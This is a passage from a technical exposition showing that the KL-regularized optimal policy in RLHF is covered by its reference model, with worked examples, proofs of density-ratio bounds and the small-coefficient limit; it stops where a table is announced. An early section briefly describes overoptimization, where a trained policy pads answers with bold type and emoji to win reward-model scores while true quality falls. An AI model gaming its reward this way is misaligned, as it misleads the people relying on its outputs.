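# Why the KL-regularized optimal policy is always covered by its reference model

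## The training objective, the reference model and the meaning of coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to people's judgements of its responses. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect ratings or comparisons of its responses, and train it to produce responses that score well. They usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and this training is called KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

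A learner gets information only about responses on which it has feedback, so it matters whether the starting model ever writes the responses that the ideal trained model would write. Theorists call this property coverage, and in most of reinforcement learning they have to assume it. When training uses a KL penalty and data from the starting model, coverage follows from the objective. Since 2024, theorists have used this fact in a series of results showing how little data such training can need.

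### The objective on a single prompt

Suppose the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" has only three possible responses: soak the shirt in cold water, scrub it with hot water, or follow a longer recipe with dish soap and hydrogen peroxide. A language model is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. A reward r(x,y) scores each response. The KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model after fine-tuning on example answers and before any training on reward. In this example, π_ref assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, in order, and their rewards are 0.6, 0 and 1, so π_ref produces the best response only about once in a hundred tries.

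For one prompt, the KL divergence of π from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the number of times likelier π makes a response than the reference does. The divergence is the average of its logarithm over the responses that π itself writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. By the convention that Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, state explicitly, it is infinite as soon as π gives any probability to a response that the reference never writes. The regularized objective is

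J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · E[ KL(π‖π_ref) ],

with prompts x from a fixed distribution and responses y from π. The KL coefficient β > 0 sets the price of distance. For the stain question, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Half cold soak, half recipe | 0.80 | 1.79 | 0.62 | −0.99 |
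| Always the recipe | 1.00 | 4.61 | 0.54 | −3.61 |

At β = 0.1, the mixture scores higher on the regularized objective than the policy with the highest reward. At β = 1, both score lower than the reference because the divergence penalty exceeds their gain in reward. Many theorists write the coefficient on the divergence as 1/η, where η = 1/β, so a small β or a large η means weak regularization. Some also write π_0 for the reference.

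Developers need the penalty because they do not know the true reward. They fit a reward model to human judgements of a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could write. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type and emoji to get a higher score from the reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, called overoptimization. The policy drifts away from the responses that people labelled and towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, so true quality falls while the modelled reward keeps rising. Developers hope that a policy kept near the reference will stay where the reward model is still accurate.

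### One prompt, one response, one piece of feedback

Most of the theory studies a simplified version of this process called the contextual bandit. In each round, a prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution, and the learner picks one response and receives feedback. The learner's choices don't affect the next prompt. Theorists call the prompt a context (x or s) and the response an action (a), and they treat a whole answer as a single action, whatever its length.

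The feedback may be a rating, such as a score from 1 to 5, or a 0 or 1 for a mathematics problem with a known answer. In the model, a rating is the true reward plus random noise, and the learner can estimate r by least squares. More often people compare two responses, which, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, note, is easier for them than giving an absolute score. The standard description of such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers y to y′ depend only on the difference in reward:

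P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In the example, people would prefer the recipe to the cold soak about 60% of the time and to the hot scrub about 73% of the time. The learner then looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. The learner cannot recover the absolute level of reward from comparisons, since adding the same number to every response's reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But this shift also adds the same constant to J for every policy, so the best policy does not change. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) therefore uses one objective for both ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons, and changes only how the learner estimates r.

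In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed dataset, and the usual assumption is that the reference model generated every response in it. In each round of the online setting, the learner generates responses with its current policy, gets feedback on them, and updates the policy.

### Why a learner needs coverage

Suppose the reference model answers the stain question 1,000 times and people rate the answers. About ten of the answers will be the recipe, which is enough for a rough estimate of its reward. If the reference model wrote the recipe only once in a million tries, the chance of it appearing among the 1,000 answers would be about 0.1%. The learner would almost certainly have to extrapolate the recipe's reward from other answers.

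If the reward model has mean squared error ε² over responses from the reference model, its error on a response with reference probability p can be as large as ε/√p, because that response adds only p times its squared error to the mean. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can avoid this problem if it relies on sampling from the reference and querying an imperfect reward model. For any such algorithm, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a target policy with coverage coefficient at most C such that the algorithm's expected reward is at least ¼·√(C·ε²) below the target policy's. With ε = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the loss is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

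Collecting new data during training does not always improve the policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies a bandit with only two responses. The learner uses an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For small β, the paper constructs a reference under which, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best J by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The reference gives the better response so little probability that the learner may never try it.

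A learner that deliberately tries unusual responses can learn from less feedback. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) examined policies built from a linear reward, for which such exploration makes the amount of feedback needed independent of coverage. However, the number of samples that any algorithm in their framework must draw from the model still grows with the coverage coefficient, so poor coverage increases computation even when it does not increase the feedback needed.

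Without a KL penalty, the reference model can cover the optimal policy arbitrarily poorly. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model writes B with probability p. If B's reward is higher by 0.01, the policy with the highest expected reward always writes B, which makes B 1/p times as likely as under the reference. If p is one in a million, this ratio is a million, and it grows without bound as p shrinks. Wu and colleagues point out that theorists normally take the unregularized optimum to be deterministic, and that the ratio between two deterministic policies can be infinite. With the KL penalty, always writing B would raise the expected reward by at most 0.01 but incur a penalty of β·log(1/p), which is 1.38 when β = 0.1 and p is one in a million.

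The central claim is that the policy maximizing J makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does, where R is the gap between the largest and smallest rewards for the prompt. In the two-response example, R is 0.01, so at β = 0.1 the factor of a million falls to at most 1.11 for any p.

The claim holds for the exact maximizer. A small KL divergence alone does not guarantee coverage, because the divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, and one enormous ratio can add little to it. If a policy shifts 1% of its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a billion samples, the ratio for that response is ten million, but the divergence is only about 0.15. The claim also applies only to coverage by the reference. When some other policy generated the dataset, Hao and colleagues have to assume that this policy covers the optimum.

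### Measures of coverage

Write π* for the policy that maximizes J. The coverage coefficient is its largest density ratio,

C = max over x and y of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* and count 0/0 as 0, so responses with zero probability under both policies do not affect C. Foster and colleagues informally explain C as the number of responses one must draw from the reference before getting a high-reward one by chance. If the data came from another policy, that policy's probabilities replace those of the reference in the denominator.

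A gentler measure averages the ratio over the responses that π* writes:

C_avg = E over y from π* of [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

This is the coefficient in the lower bound of Huang, Block and colleagues. It never exceeds C, and it can be far smaller when the largest ratios fall on responses that π* rarely produces. For the policy that gives cold soak and recipe equal probability, the largest ratio is 50 and the average is about 25.

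Both are single-policy measures, since each concerns how well the reference covers one target. All-policy coverage requires a bound on the ratio for every policy the learner might consider. If that includes every possible policy, the reference must give each response a probability of at least 1/C, as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes. This gives no useful bound for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, so some text has a probability below 10^−469 and the coefficient exceeds 10^469. A milder condition covers only the policies within a set KL distance of the reference. In their paper on overoptimization, Huang and colleagues call single-policy coverage the gold standard for offline learning, because an algorithm whose data needs depend only on the target's coverage can handle a dataset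 that covers other policies badly.

One can also measure coverage with the whole distribution of the ratio. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a coverage profile, which is the probability that a response from the target policy has a ratio of N or more, and proves that this probability is at most KL/log(N/e). The policy with the one-in-a-billion response nearly reaches this bound. At N = ten million, the bound is almost exactly 1%, which is the amount of probability the policy moved.

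Density ratios treat responses as unrelated, whereas a reward model usually connects them. Someone who has learned that people like clear steps in cleaning advice knows something about a recipe they have never seen rated. Reward-error coverage, written D², takes this into account. For a class of candidate reward functions,

D²(x,y) = sup over candidates g and h of [ g(x,y) − h(x,y) ]² / E_ref[ (g − h)² ],

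where E_ref averages over prompts and over responses from the reference. It measures how far two candidates can disagree at one response, compared with their average disagreement on the reference's data. The all-policy version takes the largest value over all prompts and responses, and the single-policy version, D²_π*, takes the average over responses from π*.

In a linear model the reward is θ·φ(x,y), where φ lists d features of the response. With Σ = E_ref[φφᵀ], the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

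D²(x,y) ≤ φ(x,y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x,y).

With a single feature, the right-hand side is φ² divided by its average over reference data. A response whose feature is twice the typical size then has a D² of at most 4, even if the reference model generates it only once in a billion samples. Zhao and colleagues show that with d features, a suitable reference model brings D² down to the order of d. For comparison data, they subtract an offset for each prompt from the numerator and put a variance in the denominator, because the absolute level of reward can't be determined from comparisons.

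If instead the rewards of different prompt-response pairs are unrelated, D²(x,y) is one over the probability of that pair in the data. The single-policy average D²_π* is then the sum of π*/π_ref over all pairs, which is at most C times the number of prompts times the number of responses. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) give this inequality in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* and warn that in general neither C nor D²_π* bounds the other up to a constant factor.

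### Suboptimality, regret and rates

The suboptimality of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π). Because J includes the KL penalty, a policy with zero suboptimality can still earn less raw reward than the best response offers. Its raw reward falls short of any other policy π′'s by at most its suboptimality plus β·KL(π′‖π_ref). When π′ always gives the recipe, the second term is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01. In the online setting, where the policy changes from round to round, the corresponding measure is regret, the sum of the policies' suboptimalities over T rounds.

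A learner has a slow rate if its suboptimality falls as 1/√n with n samples, and a fast rate if it falls as 1/n. Reaching suboptimality ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples at the slow rate and 1/ε at the fast rate, so going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as much data at the slow rate and ten times as much at the fast one. In online learning, the corresponding regret over T rounds grows as √T or log T. For bandits without regularization, the slow rate is the best any algorithm can achieve in the worst case.

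Early analyses of the KL-regularized bandit also gave the slow rate. According to Zhao, Ye and colleagues, those analyses bounded the suboptimality by twice the all-policy coefficient times the average reward error. That error falls as 1/√n, so the bound requires on the order of C²/ε² samples. The fast-rate proofs use the squared error, which falls as 1/n, but they still need a coverage measure to extend the estimate from responses generated by the reference model to those the learned policy will generate.

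## The formula for the optimal policy and the bound on its density ratio

With a KL penalty, theorists can bound the coverage coefficient before anyone collects data, because the policy that maximizes J has an explicit formula. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[ exp( r(x,y)/β ) ].

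The density ratio of π* to the reference is therefore exp(r/β)/Z, and an upper bound on the ratio only requires a lower bound on Z.

### Completing the divergence

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Since r equals β·log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm of the penalty:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

= −β · Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

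The last sum looks like a KL divergence, but the terms in its denominator add up to Z instead of one. Dividing them by Z turns them into π*, and the correction is a constant:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only maximizer and the highest possible value of J is β·log Z. Subtracting J(π) from this maximum gives

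J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

A policy's suboptimality is thus β times its divergence from the optimal policy. With many prompts, the argument applies to each one separately, and both sides of the identity are averaged over prompts. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the formula and the identity in one lemma. For problems with many steps, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves a version of the identity in which the divergence is between distributions over whole trajectories.

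As an example, suppose a child asks a small model why the sky is blue, and the model has four possible answers. The most common one is that the sky reflects the sea. The others are that sunlight bounces off the air, that air scatters blue light more than red, and a longer answer that also explains why the sky doesn't look violet. Their reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At β = 0.2, the factors exp(r/β) are e^1, e^2.5, e^4 and e^5, or about 2.72, 12.18, 54.60 and 148.41. Weighting them by the reference probabilities gives

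Z = 1.903 + 2.436 + 4.914 + 1.484 ≈ 10.74.

Dividing each factor by Z gives the density ratios. The table also shows the result for β = 1, where Z is only 1.41.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | Ratio, β = 0.2 | π*, β = 0.2 | Ratio, β = 1 | π*, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the sea | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.86 | 0.605 |
| Bounces off the air | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.227 | 1.17 | 0.233 |
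| Blue scatters more | 0.09 | 0.8 | 5.08 | 0.458 | 1.58 | 0.142 |
| Scattering, and why not violet | 0.01 | 1.0 | 13.82 | 0.138 | 1.92 | 0.019 |

At β = 0.2, the best answer becomes almost 14 times as likely, but it started at 1%, so the optimal policy still gives it less often than the answer about the sea. J is 0.322 for the reference and β·log Z = 0.475 for the optimum. A policy that always gives the best answer has J = 1 − 0.2·log 100 = 0.079, which is 0.396 below the optimum. The identity gives the same gap, because the divergence of this policy from π* is log(1/0.138) = 1.98, and 0.2 · 1.98 = 0.396.

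A response gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds β·log Z. Here that threshold is 0.475, and the second answer's reward of 0.5 is just above it.

### Where the formula comes from

The calculation is much older than language models. For any function h with a finite average of e^h under the reference,

log E_ref[ e^h ] = max over π of { E_π[h] − KL(π‖π_ref) },

and setting h = r/β and multiplying by β gives the maximum of J. According to Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, an exercise in Kullback's work of 1959 covers the finite case, and statisticians generally credit the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976. Zellner rediscovered it in 1988. Physicists know it as the Gibbs variational principle, in which π* is the Boltzmann distribution at temperature β and −log Z is a free energy. In Bayesian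 statistics, the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the principle and the formula for π* from one algebraic identity and the fact that KL divergences are nonnegative, without calculus or convexity theory. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) instead differentiates the objective under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Completing the divergence also gives the exact loss of every other policy.

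Control theorists used the formula well before anyone applied it to language models. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes problems in which a system has passive dynamics, meaning the way it moves when left alone, and a controller can change the transition probabilities but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from those dynamics. One example is a fair coin with an additional penalty of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The optimal controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time. The formula gives the same number with β = 1 and reward equal to minus the outcome's penalty, since e^(−1)/(e^(−1) + 1) = 0.27. A coin that always landed tails would avoid the penalty for heads but incur a divergence of log 2 = 0.69, which is more than the optimal total penalty of 0.38.

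Kappen and colleagues apply the formula to whole trajectories. The optimal distribution multiplies the probability of each uncontrolled trajectory by the exponential of minus its total cost, and the optimal cost is −log Z. They call this result surprising because it expresses the best achievable cost as an average over uncontrolled behaviour. For a language model, one could therefore in principle estimate the best possible J by averaging exp(r/β) over responses from the reference, without training a model.

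Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results on their own, as Dymetman recounts. Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the divergence to π*. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula into DPO. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β·log Z(x).

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so log Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers one response then depends only on policy probabilities, and developers can fit the policy to comparisons directly. The formula is now standard in bandit theory, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites it as well known.

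*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the formula to predict the policy that training on a new reward would produce. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its exponential is the product of the old rewards' exponentials, each raised to its weight. The new optimal policy is then proportional to the reference times the product of the old density ratios, each raised to the same weight. The paper tests this on small language models trained for properties such as readability and vocabulary diversity, and on models trained with learned rewards. For rewards that combined the old ones, the predicted policies recovered most of the reward gain of actual training, often with errors comparable to those of a second training run.

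These experiments suggest that trained policies at least roughly follow the formula. But two of the training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so the stated β does not determine how far the policy moves. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore also tested a version that multiplies the log ratios by an extra scaling factor, which has the same effect on the distribution over complete responses as changing β.

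### The two-sided bound

Let r_min and r_max be the smallest and largest rewards for a prompt, so R = r_max − r_min. Every value of exp(r/β) lies between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β). Z is an average of these values, so it lies in the same interval. The ratio is largest when the numerator is as large as possible and Z as small as possible, and therefore

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x) ≤ exp(r_max/β)/exp(r_min/β) = exp(R/β).

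Swapping the largest and smallest values gives the lower bound, exp(−R/β). In the example, R is 0.8, so the ratios must lie between e^(−4) ≈ 0.018 and e^4 ≈ 54.6 at β = 0.2, and between 0.45 and 2.23 at β = 1.

The proof uses only the range of r, so it also holds for a poor estimate of the reward function. Wu and colleagues show that for any function f with values between 0 and 1, the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(ηf) has ratios between exp(−η) and exp(η). Any policy that a learner computes this way from a reward estimate in this range therefore satisfies the same bound as the true optimum, which is why their greedy algorithms need no deliberate exploration.

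Only the range of rewards within a prompt matters for the bound. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to the prompt multiplies exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves in a lemma. For example, a reward model may give scores from 0 to 1 over all prompts but score every answer to an easy arithmetic question between 0.90 and 0.95. At β = 0.1, the bound for that question is exp(0.5) = 1.65, while the range over all prompts would give exp(10), or about 22,000. The bound depends on R and β only through R/β, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

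The same argument applies when developers minimize a cost. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost of a model's draft as the expected amount of editing by users, which lies between 0 and c_max. The optimal policy reweights the reference by exp(−cost/β), so it makes no draft more than exp(c_max/β) times as likely as the reference does.

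No smaller bound can hold in general if it depends only on R and β. Take two responses whose rewards differ by R, and let p be the reference probability of the better one. Its ratio is

exp(R/β) / [ p·exp(R/β) + 1 − p ].

As p goes to zero, the denominator goes to one and the ratio approaches exp(R/β). With R/β = 4, the ratio is 8.6 at p = 0.1, 35.5 at p = 0.01 and 54.3 at p = 0.0001. The limit is 54.6, and the ratio stays strictly below it for every positive p. The ratio of the worse response approaches the lower bound, exp(−R/β), as that response's probability under the reference goes to zero.

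The two extremes cannot occur together, because the largest ratio is always exactly exp(R/β) times the smallest. Dividing the ratio for one response y by the ratio for another response y′ cancels Z and leaves exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β). In the four-answer example at β = 0.2, the largest ratio is 13.82 and the smallest is 0.253, so the factor is 54.6. If the best response's ratio is close to the upper bound, the worst response must keep nearly all of its reference probability.

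### Sharper bounds from the reference's own rewards

The exponential bound replaces Z with the smallest value it could take. The bound is loose when the reference model produces some good responses, since these raise Z. In the example, the best answer's probability is multiplied by 13.8, while the bound allows 54.6, mostly because the third answer, with a reward of 0.8, contributes almost half of Z.

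One improvement uses the average reward of the reference. The reference itself achieves J(π_ref) = E_ref[r], since its divergence from itself is zero, and the maximum β·log Z cannot be lower. Hence Z ≥ exp(E_ref[r]/β), and

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp( ( r(x,y) − E_ref[r] ) / β ).

A response can gain probability only if its reward is above the average reward under the reference model. Here that average is 0.322, so the bound for the best answer falls from e^4 = 54.6 to e^3.39 = 29.7. At β = 1 the bound is 1.97, close to the true ratio of 1.92.

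Another improvement uses only the ranking of the responses. Keep in Z only the terms for responses that score at least as well as y. Each of them has a factor of at least exp(r(y)/β), so

Z(x) ≥ exp( r(x,y)/β ) · π_ref( responses with reward at least r(x,y) ),

and dividing exp(r/β) by both sides gives

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ 1 / π_ref( responses with reward at least r(x,y) ).

This rank bound contains neither β nor R. If the reference model generates a response at least as good as y one time in ten, then y is at most ten times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference, however small β is. The table compares the three bounds at β = 0.2.

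| Answer | True ratio | Range bound | Mean-reward bound | Rank bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the sea | 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Bounces off the air | 1.13 | 54.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Blue scatters more | 5.1 | 54.6 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Scattering, and why not violet | 13.8 | 54.6 | 29.7 | 100 |

For the best answer, the rank bound is the weakest of the three at this β but the strongest at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the true ratio is 42, the rank bound is still 100, the mean-reward bound is about 880 and the range bound is 2,981.

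The rank bound is most useful when many different responses are equally good. Suppose a mathematics problem gives reward 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model solves it 20% of the time. Under the rank bound, no correct solution can become more than five times as likely, whereas the range bound at β = 0.1 allows a factor of about 22,000. The factor of five holds even if a particular solution has a reference probability of 10^−50, because the rank bound depends on the total probability of all correct solutions.

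This distinguishes the rank bound from a simpler cap that also doesn't depend on β. Because no probability exceeds one, the ratio for y is at most 1/π_ref(y|x). *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses the logarithm of this cap in a proof. For the solution with probability 10^−50, the cap is 10^50. The rank bound is never larger than this cap, because the set of responses that score at least as well as y always includes y.

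The responses with the highest reward, called the top set A*, have the largest density ratio, so the coverage coefficient C for a prompt is their ratio. C is at most the smallest of exp(R/β), exp((r_max − E_ref[r])/β) and 1/π_ref(A*).

### How far the optimum moves from the reference

The bounds on the density ratio also bound the divergence KL(π*‖π_ref), which is the average log ratio over responses from π*. No log ratio exceeds R/β, so the divergence does not either. The rank bound limits every log ratio, and therefore the divergence, to log(1/π_ref(A*)), because the set of responses at least as good as y always contains A*. This second limit also follows from the optimality of π*. A policy that samples from the reference but keeps only responses in A* earns the highest possible reward at a divergence of exactly log(1/π_ref(A*)). If π* had a larger divergence, this policy would have at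 least as much reward and a smaller penalty, so π* would not be optimal.

When β is large, a third bound is much smaller than either. Averaging exp(−r/β) over responses from π* cancels the exponential weights and leaves 1/Z. Writing m for the average reward under π*, the divergence is then

KL(π*‖π_ref) = m/β − log Z = log E_π*[ exp( −(r − m)/β ) ].

Hoeffding's lemma bounds such averages. If a random variable X lies in an interval of length R, the average of exp(s·(X − E[X])) is at most exp(s²R²/8). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) combines the corresponding inequality, with the same constant 1/8, with the variational formula to bound the error of randomized predictors. Here s is −1/β, and the result is

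KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ R² / (8β²).

The table gives the three bounds and the true divergence for the question about the sky.

| β | R/β | R²/(8β²) | log(1/π_ref(A*)) | True KL(π*‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 4.61 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 4.61 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 4.61 | 2.35 |

The quadratic bound is smaller than R/β whenever β is greater than R/8. The bound R/β is the smallest of the three only when it lies between 8 and log(1/π_ref(A*)), which requires the reference model to generate a best response less than once in about 3,000 samples. In the example, it generates the best answer once in a hundred samples, so R/β is never the smallest.

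A strong penalty also limits how much the reward can improve. Averaging the log ratio over π* and then over π_ref, and subtracting, gives

E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = β · [ KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) ].

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the second divergence by R²/(8β²) as well, so the expected reward rises by at most R²/(4β). In the example, it rises from 0.322 to 0.653 at β = 0.2, but only to 0.371 at β = 1.

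### Sampling the optimum by rejection

Given exact rewards for every response and the highest reward, r_max, rejection sampling can generate responses from π* without any training. It draws a response y from the reference, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), and draws again after a rejection. The acceptance probability is proportional to the density ratio. Accepted responses therefore appear in proportion to π_ref·exp(r/β), so their distribution is π*.

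At β = 0.2, this method accepts the answer about the sea 1.8% of the time, the second answer 8.2%, the third 36.8% and the best answer always. In 10,000 draws from the reference, the four answers would appear about 7,000, 2,000, 900 and 100 times, and the method would keep about 128, 164, 331 and 100 of them. The proportions among these 723 accepted answers are 0.177, 0.227, 0.458 and 0.138, the same as the formula gives.

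The overall acceptance probability is Z·exp(−r_max/β), so an accepted response takes exp(r_max/β)/Z draws on average. This number is also the density ratio of the best response, and therefore the coverage coefficient C. In the example, it is 13.8 at β = 0.2 and 1.92 at β = 1. Foster and colleagues informally describe C as the number of draws it takes to get a high-reward response by chance, and in this procedure C is exactly the average number of draws per accepted response.

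The bounds on C are also bounds on the average number of draws per accepted response. For the mathematics problem that the reference solves 20% of the time, five draws are enough on average at any β. When good responses are rare, the only useful bound left is exp(R/β), which is about 22,000 draws at R/β = 10 and nearly 500 million at R/β = 20. If the highest reward is unknown, any upper bound M on the reward can replace it, but this multiplies the average number of draws by exp((M − r_max)/β).

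### What the bound requires

The bound describes the exact maximizer of J over all possible policies. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that a trained policy may not reach it, because the model has finite capacity and optimization is imperfect. Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β·log(π/π_ref), but the range of this implicit reward can be far larger than R. This can happen even when π is close to optimal for J, because the shortfall in J is β times the KL divergence between π and the maximizer, and a small divergence allows a very large ratio π/π_ref at a single response.

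The formula also requires Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is when the number of responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. The exponential bound requires a lower limit on the reward as well, since otherwise R is infinite. If the rewards of responses from the reference are normally distributed with variance σ², Z is finite for every β and the divergence of π* from the reference is σ²/(2β²), but the density ratio has no upper limit. The rank bound still holds for each response. With heavier upper tails, Z can be infinite, and then no optimal policy exists.

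As Ji and colleagues note, multiplying by exp(r/β) cannot create probability where the reference has none. Todorov imposes the same restriction on his controllers and counts it as an advantage, because it stops them from jumping to a goal through physically impossible moves. If a reference language model never writes a correct proof, the optimal policy never writes one either, and the reference covers that policy perfectly. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If the reference writes the proof once in a trillion tries and R/β is 4, the optimal policy writes it at most once in about 18 billion tries.

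## What the optimal policy becomes as the KL coefficient shrinks

The bound exp(R/β) grows without limit as β falls, but the density ratio often levels off. In the question about the sky, the best answer has a reference probability of 0.01, so its ratio cannot exceed 100. At β = 0.05 its ratio is 86, while the bound is nearly 9 million. At β = 0.02 the ratio is 99.96 and the bound is about 2 × 10^17. When β is small, the coverage coefficient depends mainly on how often the reference model writes a best response.

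### The limiting policy

Take one prompt and write ρ for π_ref(A*), the probability that the reference gives to the highest-scoring responses. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula for π* by exp(r_max/β) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp( −(r_max − r(y))/β ) / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′)·exp( −(r_max − r(y′))/β ).

For a response in A* the exponential factor is 1 at every β. For any other response it goes to zero as β does. The denominator therefore falls to ρ, and

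π*(y) → π_ref(y)/ρ if y is in A*, and π*(y) → 0 otherwise.

Sampling from the reference and discarding everything outside A* produces this distribution. As the KL coefficient shrinks, the density ratio of a best response rises toward 1/ρ, so the rank bound becomes exact in the limit.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limit the filtered model and gives an example with five responses. Their reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limiting policy gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are their old probabilities divided by 0.5. Without a penalty, every policy that uses only the three correct responses earns the same reward, including one that always repeats the first. The penalty breaks this tie. For any policy q that uses only responses in A*,

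KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖limit) + log(1/ρ),

so the limiting policy is the cheapest way to earn the highest reward.

Only responses with exactly equal rewards keep their reference proportions to each other. Suppose a grader adds 0.001 to the score of correct solutions that use a certain layout. At β = 0.1, this bonus multiplies their odds against other correct solutions by 1.01. At β = 0.0001, the factor is e^10, and nearly all the probability goes to the favoured layout. If a single response has the highest reward, the limit is a policy that always gives that response. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this limit as one reason image generators lose variety when trained on a reward.

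How small β must be depends on the gap Δ between the best and second-best rewards. π* assigns probability at most (1 − ρ)/ρ · exp(−Δ/β) to responses outside A*, so β must be well below Δ/log(1/ρ) for the limit to describe π* well. In the question about the sky, Δ is 0.2 and Δ/log(1/ρ) is 0.043.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

The calculation is simplest when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, as in mathematics problems with a known answer. Let p be the reference's probability of success. The correct responses contribute p·e^(1/β) to Z and the wrong ones contribute 1 − p, so the optimal policy succeeds with probability

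p* = p·e^(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p·e^(1/β) ).

Every correct response has the same density ratio, p*/p. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, since

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

The penalty thus allows training to multiply the odds of success by e^(1/β). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result in logarithmic form and notes that p* stays below 1 at every positive β if the reference is imperfect. The table shows a problem that the reference solves once in a hundred tries and one it solves once in a million.

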